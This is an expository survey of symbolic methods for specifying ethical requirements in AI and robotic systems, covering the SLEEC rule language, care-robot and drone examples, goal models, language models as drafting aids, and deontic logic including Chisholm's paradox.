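# Symbolic methods for representing ethical requirements in AI systems

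## What an ethical requirement is and what it means to write one symbolically

An ethical requirement is a statement, made for moral reasons, of what a particular system must, may or must not do. A hospital might require that a care robot never expose an undressed patient to view, and a car maker might require that a driverless car keep to its destination unless the passenger asks for another. Symbolic methods write such requirements in a formal language, whose symbols have defined meanings, so that a program can draw conclusions from them by rule. A computer can then work out what the system ought to do in a given situation, search for situations in which two requirements clash, and compare the system's behaviour with what its makers promised. Much of the difficulty is in first deciding what each word of the requirement means.

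### Values, principles, norms and requirements

Four terms recur in this work, though not all authors use them the same way. A *value* is something people care about, such as privacy. A *principle* turns the value into general guidance, such as "respect people's privacy". A *norm* is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids something, such as a rule that carers must draw the curtains before they undress a patient. A *requirement* applies to one system with known equipment. For example, a robot that can work the curtains in a particular house must keep them closed while its user is undressed. *Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* quotes a definition by Guizzardi and colleagues that describes ethical requirements as "derived from ethical principles or ethical codes (norms)" but does not specify how to derive them.

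An ethical requirement can seldom be deduced from the value behind it. Aydemir and Dalpiaz (2018), in *A Roadmap for Ethics-Aware Software Engineering*, refine the value of diversity into the requirement that "user interfaces shall attract both female and male users equally". Another team could start from the same value and write a requirement about age or language. Phrasing a principle as a requirement also does not make it precise. Guizzardi and Guizzardi (2024), in *Ontology-Based Requirements Engineering*, turn four principles into requirements on a driverless car. The requirement that the car may not change destination without the passenger's explicit request is easy to test, but the requirement that it shall drive defensively is about as vague as the principle it comes from, doing no harm.

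In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) derive several rules for a robot from one principle, dignity in adult care. They call dignity a norm, where others would call it a value. A 2014 British regulation requires care services to protect users' privacy and autonomy, so the robot should keep sensitive personal information confidential unless the user permits disclosure. For the social side of dignity, the robot should address the user as Doctor or Rabbi if the user prefers it, and for the cultural side, it should help with religious vestments. Townsend and colleagues call these SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. They do not think the rules cover everything in the principle, since a set of rules about privacy puts only some features of privacy into practice.

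Sileno and Zurek (2026) argue in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* that norms and values also differ in how one judges conduct by them. Given the facts, conduct either complies with a norm or violates it, but it promotes or undermines a value to some degree. In computing terms, norms resemble constraints that a solution must satisfy, and values resemble quantities to maximise. A robot that keeps the curtains closed complies fully with its privacy rule, but the loss to a user who wanted daylight can be small or large. Sileno and Zurek note that hard constraints can prevent valuable behaviour in this way, so people have to keep checking whether the norms still serve the values behind them.

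### The curtain rule

The example that later researchers have taken up most readily comes from Townsend and colleagues. Their robot helps a person to dress at home. It has cameras, voice recognition and a touch screen, it receives readings from the user's smart watch, it can call a support team, and it can open and close the curtains through the home automation system. One of its rules, in ordinary words, runs as follows:

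> When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it does so unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Obeying the request respects the user's autonomy. The exception for undress protects privacy, and the exception for distress recognizes that a refusal might itself cause psychological harm. An "unless" clause like these is a *defeater*, which cancels or replaces the response that would otherwise follow. Someone could reasonably object that a robot should be least willing to give up a person's privacy when that person is highly distressed. Townsend and colleagues leave that trade-off to the stakeholders, meaning users, carers, lawyers and anyone else with a say in the system or affected by it, and writing the rule in logic records their decision without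 improving it.

### Rules, examples and instructions

A developer could try to get the same behaviour without writing a formal rule, for instance by letting the machine learn from examples. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a program by Anderson and Anderson that received pairs of actions, a judgement of which was more ethical, and numbers for how much harm, benefit or respect for autonomy each involved. The program extracted a general preference from these. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for right choices and penalises wrong ones. Learning reduces the need to choose a moral theory in advance, and might cope better with situations nobody foresaw. Charisi and colleagues doubt that it removes the need entirely, because whoever decides which features of a case to give the program (consequences but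 not motives, say) has already partly chosen a theory. They also object that a learned system is hard to certify. Even if it handles the curtains correctly nearly every time, an inspector may have no grounds for saying that it always will. The Andersons' program is a partial exception, because it learns a rule that people can read.

Developers can also write instructions in ordinary language for a language model to follow. Sileno and Zurek include "constitutional AI" in this approach, where written principles guide how a model regulates its own output. *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026) discusses developers who encode values in repository context files, the notes that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. Anyone can write such an instruction, and "highly distressed" needs no definition because the model already has an understanding of the phrase from training. But the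 instruction has no fixed set of consequences. Two models, or one model on two occasions, may apply it differently to the same user, and a program cannot list everything that follows from it.

A symbolic representation has exactly the consequences that its definitions give it. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, work with a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. In English, their consent requirement restricts monitoring to the vital signs that the patient has authorised. Their formula is:

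∀s ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(s)

That is, for every sensor s, if the patient's consent status is "full" and s is not an authorised sensor, the system does not monitor s. The English sentence does not include the condition about full consent. Anyone who can read the symbols can see that this condition excludes patients who consent only in part, who therefore need another formula.

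Charisi and colleagues think symbolic methods suit limited domains whose situations designers can predict, and they see it as a strength that designers can verify such a system before anyone uses it. But designers have to write down every piece of common sense the reasoning needs, and the more expressive the formal language, the more computation the reasoning takes. Language models have since made background knowledge much easier to obtain, but a formula still contains only what its writers put into it. In practice, designers combine symbolic methods with other approaches. The curtain rule is symbolic, for example, but the robot uses machine learning to judge whether its user is distressed.

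### What a formal version has to settle

A carer would understand the curtain rule at once. A programmer who wants to turn it into formulas soon has questions.

The request triggers the rule, so the programmer needs to know what counts as a request and whether a visitor can make one. In the original wording, the user "tells" the robot to open the curtains and the robot "tells" the user why it will not. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that the word means "asks" in the first case and "says" in the second. Each meaning needs its own symbol. The rule also applies only when someone makes a request, so it does not protect a user who undresses after the robot has opened the curtains. Townsend and colleagues have a separate rule under which the robot closes the curtains when it dresses the user, unless the room is on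 the third floor or above.

A requirement containing "unless" specifies what happens when the exception doesn't apply, but can leave open what happens when it does. Troquard and colleagues give the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", which means that Ana attends if she is anywhere else. Most listeners also infer that she will be absent if she is in Rome, but the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may then join remotely. Likewise, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" specifies only what to do when the user is dressed. The rule needs a further clause, beginning "in that case", to specify what to do when the user is undressed.

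The order of the exceptions matters as well. On Troquard and colleagues' reading, each exception applies only inside the one before it, so distress makes a difference only once the user is undressed. If a careless programmer swaps the two (open, unless distressed, in which case open, unless undressed, in which case refuse and explain), the robot behaves as in the right-hand column:

| User's state when asking | Rule as written | Exceptions swapped |
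|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Open | Open |
| Dressed, highly distressed | Open | Open |
| Undressed, calm | Keep closed and explain | Open |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Open | Keep closed and explain |

Both versions contain the same conditions and the same responses. The swapped one exposes the calm user and refuses the distressed one.

The curtain rule also contains vague words. For example, a user in a vest may or may not count as undressed. The robot's distress detector analyses speech and facial expressions. Such detectors usually produce a score, but the rule needs a yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold or use a logic that handles degrees. The rule also has no deadline. Silva Junior and colleagues' notation can specify one. In their patient monitor, the system has two minutes to explain a change in its own behaviour.

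### Some logical vocabulary

A *propositional formula* combines simple statements, each either true or false, using "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then". Troquard and colleagues need six statements for the curtain rule. Three describe what the robot senses (the user asks, is dressed, is highly distressed) and three describe duties (to open, not to open, to explain). Choosing true or false for each of the six describes one situation, so there are 2⁶, or 64, situations, and each additional statement doubles the number.

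A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one situation makes it true. Requirements contradict one another if no situation makes them all true, and programs called solvers search for such contradictions automatically. But a solver uses only the formulas it is given. For example, Troquard and colleagues use unrelated symbols for the duty to open and the duty not to open, so a solver would allow a situation containing both duties until an engineer added a formula to exclude it.

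Premises *entail* a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. The curtain rule, together with the facts that the user has asked and is dressed, entails a duty to open the curtains. These premises do not entail a duty to explain anything, because they can all be true when the robot has no such duty. The same solvers can test for entailment, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the denial of the conclusion are not satisfiable together.

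These notions concern a single moment, but a robot acts over time. A *trace* is a time-ordered record of events and measures. An event, such as a request, happens at an instant, while a measure, such as whether the user is dressed, is a value the system can read at any time. If a trace shows a calm, undressed user asking for the curtains to be opened at 8:01 and the robot opening them at 8:02, the robot has broken the rule.

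### Two research traditions

Machine ethics draws on moral philosophy and artificial intelligence to study how to build a machine that can act ethically by itself. In 2005 Allen and colleagues divided its methods into top-down ones, which start from a theory, bottom-up ones, which learn, and hybrids. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) describes 48 ethical machines from the literature. The philosopher James Moor drew another distinction that the field still uses. A cash machine that pays out the right sum is an *implicit* ethical agent, because its designers made it behave honestly but it contains no representation of honesty. An *explicit* ethical agent reasons from ethical principles it represents. A robot whose curtain motor loses power whenever the user is undressed would be implicit, while a robot that reasons from the curtain rule is closer to explicit.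 *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song et al., 2025) focuses mainly on explicit agents, and the rules in the work it surveys range from Kant's categorical imperative to the Highway Code.

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that finds out what people need from a system and states it precisely enough to build and test. Its researchers had long dealt with legal duties before turning to ethics in general. Breaux and colleagues, for example, checked software requirements against rights and obligations extracted from legal documents. In 2018, Aydemir and Dalpiaz complained that the profession's codes of conduct addressed only software engineers, and that users and customers had no language for expressing their ethical views. They wanted ethical requirements to go through the usual engineering cycle of articulation, specification, implementation, verification and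 validation.

Requirements engineering and machine ethics do not mean quite the same thing by "ethical". Aydemir and Dalpiaz define right behaviour as behaviour that complies with a stakeholder's preferences. A machine ethicist who starts from Kant cannot accept that, since stakeholders may prefer something wrong. An engineer can reply that no moral theory specifies what a particular patient wants. Charisi and colleagues, a group of philosophers and engineers, observed in 2017 that researchers had studied both the ethics of autonomous systems and their construction in some detail, but had paid less attention to the connection between the two. Townsend and colleagues connect them by taking their principles largely from moral philosophy and fitting their procedure into requirements engineering.

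### From a principle to a running system

To make a robot follow a principle, stakeholders and engineers first turn the principle into a written rule, and engineers then translate the rule into a formula. Next, a program checks the whole set of rules. In Silva Junior and colleagues' patient monitor, this check found a conflict that is easy to miss on paper. If a patient's change to partial consent takes effect while the system is monitoring the patient outdoors, one rule forbids further monitoring and another requires it within 300 seconds, so the controller cannot satisfy both.

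Even when a set of rules is consistent, engineers still have to check that the machine follows it. They can do this with model checking, in which a program explores every possible behaviour of a model of the system. The technique was already common in robot safety in 2017, when Charisi and colleagues noted that its use on ethical questions had only just begun. In the last step, software in the running system compares what the robot is about to do with what the rules allow. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure. If any of these steps fails, the engineers may have to return to the people who wrote the rule, because a program can show that two duties conflict but has no authority to decide which should take priority.

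## Turning principles into written rules

Requirements engineers call finding out what people need from a system *elicitation*. For an ethical requirement, this means turning a word such as "autonomy" into a sentence that a programmer can act on. Townsend and colleagues published a procedure for this in 2022, using the dressing robot as their example. They hold that applying a principle always takes judgement, and that people may revise the principle while trying to apply it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) includes that procedure in a longer process that continues through checking and building the system.

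### Capabilities, principles and proxies

The work starts from a list of capabilities, meaning what the system can perceive or do. Townsend and colleagues assume that the engineers already have this list. Calinescu and colleagues make it a separate stage because capabilities and ethical requirements affect each other. For example, a camera that lets a robot notice a fall also raises a question about visitors' privacy. Engineers may also add a communication channel to meet a duty of care, since a robot that can tell when a patient is unwell should have some way to call for help. Changing the hardware can make some questions less pressing, as an infrared or ultrasound motion sensor intrudes less on privacy than a camera-based one.

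Townsend and colleagues begin their list of principles with seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice) and add others from law, professional codes, AI guidelines, religion and custom. They deliberately leave the list unranked. A utilitarian would object that benevolence is the only basic principle and that the rest follow from it. Townsend and colleagues reply that the utilitarian still accepts the other principles, as derived ones, so the two sides can write rules together. This works until two principles clash. Unlike utilitarianism, the unranked list offers no way to settle the conflict, so the stakeholders must decide which principle matters more in that setting.

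A principle such as autonomy gives a robot nothing to detect. The stakeholders therefore choose a *proxy*, something more concrete that stands for the principle in this setting. Both groups use assent as a proxy for autonomy: the robot asks, and the user agrees or does not. For the dressing robot, three principles produced six proxies:

| Principle | Proxies | A capability that affects them |
|---|---|---|
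| Autonomy | Assent or consent; giving instructions | Voice recognition |
| Non-maleficence | Physical well-being; psychological well-being | Calling the support team |
| Privacy | Not being seen undressed; control of personal data | Opening and closing the curtains (for the first) |

The stakeholders then ask how each capability could serve or harm a proxy. A capability can affect several proxies. For instance, a voice-only call to the support team gets help to a distressed user without showing them undressed. Wherever a capability affects a proxy, someone can write a preliminary rule. Voice recognition lets the user give instructions, so one rule has the robot open the curtains when the user tells it to. Another has the robot call support by video if the user is distressed and fully dressed.

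The proxies vary in quality. A robot can record whether someone said yes, but "psychological well-being" is hardly easier to measure than non-maleficence. Even assent is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a confused user may agree to something they have not understood.

### Adding exceptions and deciding when to stop

A preliminary rule usually serves one principle, so the stakeholders look for ways it could harm other principles. The curtain rule began as a duty to obey the user, and both of its exceptions came from such reviews. Townsend and colleagues label each version of a rule with its effects. They count the exception for when the user is undressed as good for privacy and explainability but bad for autonomy and psychological health. They include the exception for distress because they judge the possible harm to a highly distressed user to be severe.

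The rule has to be reviewed again after each new exception. The curtain rule, for example, could have another exception for night-time, when the lights are off and nobody can see in. Townsend and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the exceptions, and a rule that contained them all would be too long to learn or use. They advise people to stop when further refinement no longer makes them more confident in the rule. But a group can become confident too early, and Calinescu and colleagues still list formal stopping criteria as an open problem.

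Discussion may also fail to produce agreement, or may reveal a deeper disagreement than anyone expected. Townsend and colleagues think that a fair process still makes its outcome legitimate. Calinescu and colleagues add that cancelling the project is a good result if the stakeholders cannot agree, or if the engineers cannot provide a capability that the rules require.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) offers a little evidence on how the procedure changes what people write. A philosopher and a psychologist wrote rules without guidance for a phone app that monitors chronic lung disease, and produced 19 rules with no conflicts. A lawyer and a doctor followed the mapping procedure for a robot that helps people with dementia, and produced 57 rules containing 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. The pairs then swapped systems,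 and this time a program also checked their rules. They finished with 26 and 28 rules and no remaining faults, but the work took at least twice as long as the guided writing alone. Going through every capability probably makes people write more rules, and more rules leave more room for contradiction. It is hard to conclude much else, because the pairs differed in both profession and the system they worked on, and all four people co-wrote the study.

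### The SLEEC language

English sentences still leave a programmer guessing, so the next step is to rewrite them in a language with a fixed grammar. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, developed the SLEEC language together with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. A specification in this language has two parts. The definitions list the events and measures that the rules may mention, and give each measure a type: true or false, a number, or a scale with named steps. Their main example is a firefighting drone, whose definitions include the event `CameraStart`, the true-or-false measure `personNearby` and a wind speed that is light, moderate or strong. Event names begin with a capital letter and measure names with a small one. After the definitions come the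 rules, whose grammar, slightly simplified, is short:

```
rule      ::=  when event (and condition)? then response
response  ::=  duty defeater*
duty      ::=  event (within time (otherwise response)?)?
            |  not event within time
defeater  ::=  unless condition (then response)?
```

A question mark makes the part before it optional, an asterisk allows any number of repetitions, and a vertical bar separates alternatives.

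The word `when` introduces the event that triggers the rule, along with any conditions on measures, and `then` introduces the response. `Within` sets a deadline, and `otherwise` gives a substitute response if the deadline passes. Under one rule, if the drone's camera starts near a person, the drone must sound an alarm within two seconds to warn them of the recording. If it doesn't, it must fly home. After `not`, `within` sets the length of a ban, so `not GoHome within 5 minutes` forbids the drone from flying home for the next five minutes. Every ban needs a time limit, because without one it would disable the event permanently.

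`Unless` introduces a defeater, with or without a response of its own. This rule for the drone has two:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
  unless personNearby then GoHome
  unless temperature > 35
```

Normally the drone sounds its alarm when the camera starts. If a person is near, it flies home instead, because a loud alarm beside them would be antisocial. If the temperature is above 35 degrees, the rule requires nothing, because such heat suggests a fire, which matters more than the objection to filming a bystander.

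Suppose it is hot and nobody is near. In the SLEEC language the outermost defeater, here the one about temperature, takes precedence, so the drone doesn't have to do anything. Troquard and colleagues read the curtain rule as nested. If the drone's rule were read that way, the heat would matter only if a person were near, and the drone would have to sound its alarm. Writers can get the nested version by putting curly brackets around `GoHome unless temperature > 35`.

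The curtain rule itself could look like this, with time limits chosen for illustration:

```
Curtains  when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains within 2 minutes
            unless userUndressed then not OpenCurtains within 10 minutes
            unless highlyDistressed then OpenCurtains within 2 minutes

Explain   when CurtainRequest and (userUndressed and (not highlyDistressed))
            then ExplainRefusal within 2 minutes
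```

The English rule becomes two rules because the grammar allows only one event in a response, and the robot must both keep the curtains closed and explain why. The formal version also gives the ban a duration, which the English rule did not, and this can make the requirements conflict. If an undressed user asks at 8:00 for the curtains to be opened, gets dressed and asks again at 8:02, the robot must open them by 8:04 but must not open them before 8:10.

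Without the ban, the rule would leave open what the robot does when the user is underdressed, just as a bare "unless" does in English. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that makes this gap visible by moving the exception into the trigger before checking the rule. "Open the curtains on request unless the user is underdressed" becomes "when there is a request and the user is not underdressed, open the curtains".

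Researchers disagree about whether to write rules with "unless". Getir Yaman and colleagues considered other forms, including "if ... then ... else", and found that their stakeholders strongly preferred "unless" because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. People may well find such rules easy to read and still misjudge what they imply. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) replaces "unless" with "if ... then ... else" to avoid ambiguity. Its version of the curtain rule opens the curtains if the user is dressed, keeps them closed if the user is undressed and not highly distressed, and otherwise opens them. This makes the order of the tests explicit, but it drops the user's request and the duty to explain, so a programmer who took the rule literally would build a robot that opens the curtains whenever its user is dressed.

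Other variants extend the grammar. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) lets a writer limit a rule to a scope, such as "hospital" or "night-time". It also has a word for delay, so that a duty can begin after a set time.

Non-programmers can write rules in the SLEEC language, but they need help. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a trial in which eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and a doctor, produced 233 rules. The participants forgot to define events, gave measures the wrong type and mistyped names. The software did not then flag these mistakes, so they often had to guess what was wrong. Kolyakov and colleagues have since added an editor that marks such errors and suggests completions.

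### A care robot's rules

The ALMI project built a prototype robot to help a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define its two tasks, which are to assist with cooking a simple pasta dish and to call for help after a fall or a fire. Calinescu and colleagues give three of its rules. R1 reminds the user about meals, which matters for someone who may forget to eat, but puts the reminder off if the user is busy with something private:

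```
R1  when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
      unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

R2 deals with fire and has no exceptions:

```
R2  when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

R3 deals with falls. It begins with a duty to call for help:

```
R3  when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

The rest of R3 is a defeater, which turns the duty into a temporary ban if the user does not agree to the call:

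```
      unless (not humanAssents)
      then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

R3 shows how a principle becomes a rule. The stakeholders started from beneficence, non-maleficence and human autonomy. The duty to call for help presumably serves the first two. They chose assent as the proxy for autonomy and matched it to the robot's voice recognition, which can register whether the user agrees to a call. This gave them the measure `humanAssents`, which the team added to the original design after considering the ethical frameworks. The stakeholders could then write an exception that bars the robot from calling for four minutes if the user does not assent.

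The principle of autonomy does not determine that the ban should last four minutes, or what should happen afterwards. Once the ban ends, R3 neither forbids nor requires a call. If a user who declined help is still on the floor, the rule requires nothing more of the robot unless it registers a new `HumanOnFloor` event.

The proxy causes a worse problem. `not humanAssents` is true of a user who says no, and it is equally true of a user who is unconscious. R3 therefore forbids the robot to call for help in the case where help is most urgent. Respect for autonomy gives a reason to accept a refusal, but someone who cannot answer has not refused anything. Calinescu and colleagues' remedy is to have the robot check whether the user responds at all, which requires a new capability and sends the team back to the start of the process. (R3 can also conflict with R2, if the smoke alarm sounds during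 the ban.)

### What goal models and ontologies add

Someone who reads R3 without its history sees a ban on calling for help but no reason for it. The words "autonomy" and "proxy" do not appear in the rule, and neither does the law or guideline it is based on. If that law changes, the engineers cannot tell from the rule that they need to review it.

Goal models keep this information. A goal model is a structured record of what stakeholders want from a system and which tasks achieve it. For the body-sensor network that monitors a patient's health, Silva Junior and colleagues record a goal called Vital Signs Consent. Its entry gives the source (healthcare and data-protection regulations, and medical ethics), the principle (autonomy), the proxy (assent or consent) and the value it adds (preserved autonomy and less intrusion on privacy). It also defines the goal in English and as a formula. The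 model also contains ordinary functional goals, such as monitoring vital signs, and goals for how the system should adapt when circumstances change. A program uses fixed templates to turn all these goals into SLEEC rules. Each task becomes several rules, which cover its start, time limit, completion and any event that should stop it.

Silva Junior and colleagues tested the model in a negotiation between two requirements engineers and the engineer responsible for the network. The consent rule required outdoor monitoring to stop when the patient restricted consent, but switching off the sensors would have damaged the system. The three agreed to anonymise the data, change how the network transmits them, and remove the restriction on outdoor tracking. The goal model shows what they gave up, because its entry for consent lists autonomy, whereas anonymising data protects privacy. A patient who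 did not want outdoor monitoring still gets it. No patient, lawyer or ethicist took part.

An *ontology* records what kinds of thing exist in a domain and how they are related. Guizzardi and Guizzardi, who wrote the driverless-car requirements, use one to clarify what a class of requirements means before they ask for particular ones. For example, they connect doing good with the concept of value and avoiding harm with the concept of risk. In a SLEEC rule, by contrast, events and measures are only names, so nothing in the language shows that a patient is a user or that a door cannot be open and locked at once.

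These gaps affect rule checking. Feng and colleagues, in their study of language models, give the example of a robot with two rules for a low battery. One mutes its notifications, and the other sends the user a warning. A person would immediately see that the warning won't get through, but a checking program finds no conflict because it treats `MuteNotifications` and `SendUserWarning` as unrelated symbols. An ontology of the robot's domain could supply the missing connection, but such ontologies take a lot of work to build.

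### Language models as drafters and assistants

Feng and colleagues used GPT-4 to supply these connections instead. They gave the model the grammar of the SLEEC language, the names of a system's events and measures, and a definition and example of each relation, such as "these two events can never happen together". The model had to write a justification before each verdict, which made its answers more consistent. A second program then removed suggestions that contradicted one another, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist judged the remaining suggestions.

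Across nine systems, the method produced 103 relations, and a majority of the judges accepted 53 of them. Results varied widely, from 15 of 20 right for a hospital triage robot to 1 of 9 for a system that monitors drivers' attention. With the accepted relations added, the checker found 13 faults it had previously missed, including six conflicts that would arise every time the rule applied and seven redundant rules. The count of correct suggestions does not account for relations the model overlooked. The model suggested none for the dressing robot, which had 54 events and 42 measures.

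GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better. But the filter could still remove only suggestions that contradict others, so a false suggestion that contradicts none would reach the human judges, who in this study were also co-authors.

Language models can also help people understand and repair the faults that a checker has found, as in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025). A developer can also ask a model to draft a SLEEC rule or a logical formula from the definitions and a sentence in English. A parser will reject a draft that breaks the grammar or mentions an undefined event, but it will not catch a grammatical rule that imposes the wrong duty. Modal words such as "must" sway language models' judgements of what is obligatory, so a model may turn advice into a duty because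 its author wrote emphatically.

AI agents now formalise mathematical proofs that run to thousands of pages, so the labour of writing formulas is a weaker objection to symbolic methods than it was. More of the remaining difficulty is in checking whether the formulas are the right ones.

### Why a proof checker cannot tell what someone meant

A proof checker confirms that each step from the premises to the conclusion follows by the rules of the logic. It cannot check whether the written requirements match what the stakeholder intended, because it does not use the meanings of the names in them. If an engineer replaced `humanAssents` with `m7` throughout a set of rules, every proof that worked before would still work, although no carer could say what R3 is about.

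The engineer could write the intention as another formula and prove the two equivalent, but someone would then have to check whether the new formula is right. Mathematicians face a milder form of this problem. They largely share definitions, and a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so experts can read the statement carefully and leave the proof to the machine. In a set of ethical rules, every rule is a statement that someone has to read, and stakeholders may define "assent" differently. If one thinks a user assents unless they object, and another thinks a user assents only by saying yes, both could approve R3 and expect different behaviour from the robot.

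People can still check whether a rule matches what they meant by looking at cases. A lawyer who cannot read the notation can say whether a robot should call for help when someone is lying on the floor and does not answer. But there can be too many cases to check. The systems that Kolyakov and colleagues worked with had 25 measures on average, and even if each were only true or false, 25 measures would give more than 33 million combinations. Their tool shows stakeholders the situations in which it has found a fault and omits most of the irrelevant measures. It does not flag a rule that misstates someone's intention without causing such a fault.

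## Logics of obligation, permission and prohibition

In Troquard and colleagues' formulas for the curtain rule, nothing connects the duty to open the curtains with the duty not to open them. *Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, has such connections built in. The writer puts an operator, O, in front of an ordinary statement. If c means the curtains are open, Oc means they ought to be open, and O¬c means they ought not to be.

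### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system grew out of one that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets it out, standard deontic logic adds O to propositional logic and defines the other notions from it. Something is forbidden (F) if its opposite is obligatory, and permitted (P) if its opposite is not obligatory:

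Fp = O¬p  and  Pp = ¬O¬p

Two axioms and a rule govern O:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)
- Necessitation: if p is provable, then so is Op

Under axiom K, if a conditional is obligatory and its antecedent is obligatory, then its consequent is too. For example, if it ought to be that a robot explains itself whenever it refuses a request, and it ought to refuse, then it ought to explain itself. Under axiom D, there cannot be both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. The necessitation rule makes every logical truth obligatory, such as that the curtains are either open or not. Few logicians defend this as a moral claim, but it keeps the mathematics simple.

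Logicians usually interpret O using possible worlds, which are all the ways things could be. In the ideal worlds, everyone does everything they ought to. Op is true if p is true in all the ideal worlds, Pp if p is true in at least one, and Fp if p is true in none. Axiom D corresponds to the assumption that there is at least one ideal world. The actual world need not be ideal, so Op does not entail p.

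Some results of this logic sound odd. If p is true in all ideal worlds, then so is "p or q", for any q. A robot that ought to call an ambulance therefore also ought to call an ambulance or play music. This does little harm as long as nobody concludes that playing music would fulfill the duty. A more serious problem arises when a system has already done something wrong.

### Chisholm's paradox

A *contrary-to-duty obligation* is a duty that arises when another duty has been broken, such as the duty to apologise for breaking a promise. Engineers need to specify such duties because machines can fail. The SLEEC language introduces them with the keyword `otherwise`, as in a rule that requires a firefighting drone to fly home if its alarm is late.

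Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot handle these duties. Suppose a system handles a hospital's patient records. Let d mean that the system discloses a record to an outsider, and let n mean that it notifies the patient of a disclosure.

| In English | As a formula |
|---|---|
| The system ought not to disclose the record. | O¬d |
| It ought to be that, if the system does not disclose the record, it does not notify the patient. | O(¬d → ¬n) |
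| If the system discloses the record, it ought to notify the patient. | d → On |
| The system discloses the record. | d |

A hospital could accept all four sentences without contradicting itself. The second only rules out false alarms. But the formulas lead to a contradiction in a few steps:

1. By axiom K, O(¬d → ¬n) gives O¬d → O¬n.
2. Since O¬d is given, O¬n follows. The system ought not to notify the patient.
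3. From d → On and d, On follows. The system ought to notify the patient.
4. On and O¬n together contradict axiom D.

The first two steps derive one duty from another, which logicians call *deontic detachment*. The third derives a duty from a fact, which they call *factual detachment*. Both seem reasonable, but most attempts to repair the logic restrict one or the other.

In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so a program that reasons this way could justify any action. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) gives a realistic example from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The law requires a company to process personal data lawfully and to erase any data it has processed unlawfully. The company has also agreed with a customer to keep the data if it processes them lawfully. Benzmüller and colleagues entered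 these rules in standard deontic logic, added the fact that the company had processed some data unlawfully, and ran a theorem prover. The prover derived a contradiction within milliseconds, and then proved that someone ought to kill Mary, a name used in the example.

Rewriting the second sentence as ¬d → O¬n removes the contradiction, but this formula follows from d alone, because a conditional is true in propositional logic whenever its "if" part is false. The third sentence could instead become O(d → n), but that follows from O¬d. So does O(d → ¬n), which means the logic would equally support a duty to say nothing after a disclosure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* counts such redundancy as a failure, since none of the English sentences seems to follow from the others.

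The version with ¬d → O¬n has another fault. It still yields O¬d and On, which combine into O(¬d ∧ n), a duty to keep the record private and to notify the patient that the system has disclosed it. Logicians call this consistent but unreasonable result the *pragmatic oddity*.

### Conditional obligation

The most popular repair replaces "if ... then" with a new operator that takes two statements. O(n/d) means that n is obligatory given d. Logics with this operator are called *dyadic*. Instead of dividing worlds into ideal and not ideal, they rank them from better to worse, and O(n/d) is true if n holds in the best of the worlds where d holds. The hospital's rules fit this ranking:

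| Rank | Record disclosed? | Patient notified? |
|---|---|---|
| Best | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes (a false alarm) |
| Third | Yes | Yes |
| Worst | Yes | No |

In the best world overall, the system neither discloses nor notifies, so O¬d and O¬n are true. In the best of the worlds with a disclosure, it notifies, so O(n/d) is also true. O¬n and O(n/d) do not conflict because they concern different sets of worlds. Benzmüller and colleagues encoded the GDPR rules again in system E, a dyadic logic devised by Lennart Åqvist. This time a program showed that the rules and facts were consistent, and the duty to kill Mary no longer followed.

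The logic does not allow factual detachment, the step from O(n/d) and d to On. Once the system has disclosed the record, an operator who wants to know what it ought to do now cannot derive a duty to notify. The unconditional duty not to notify still holds, because the ideal world has not changed. Allowing factual detachment would bring the paradox back.

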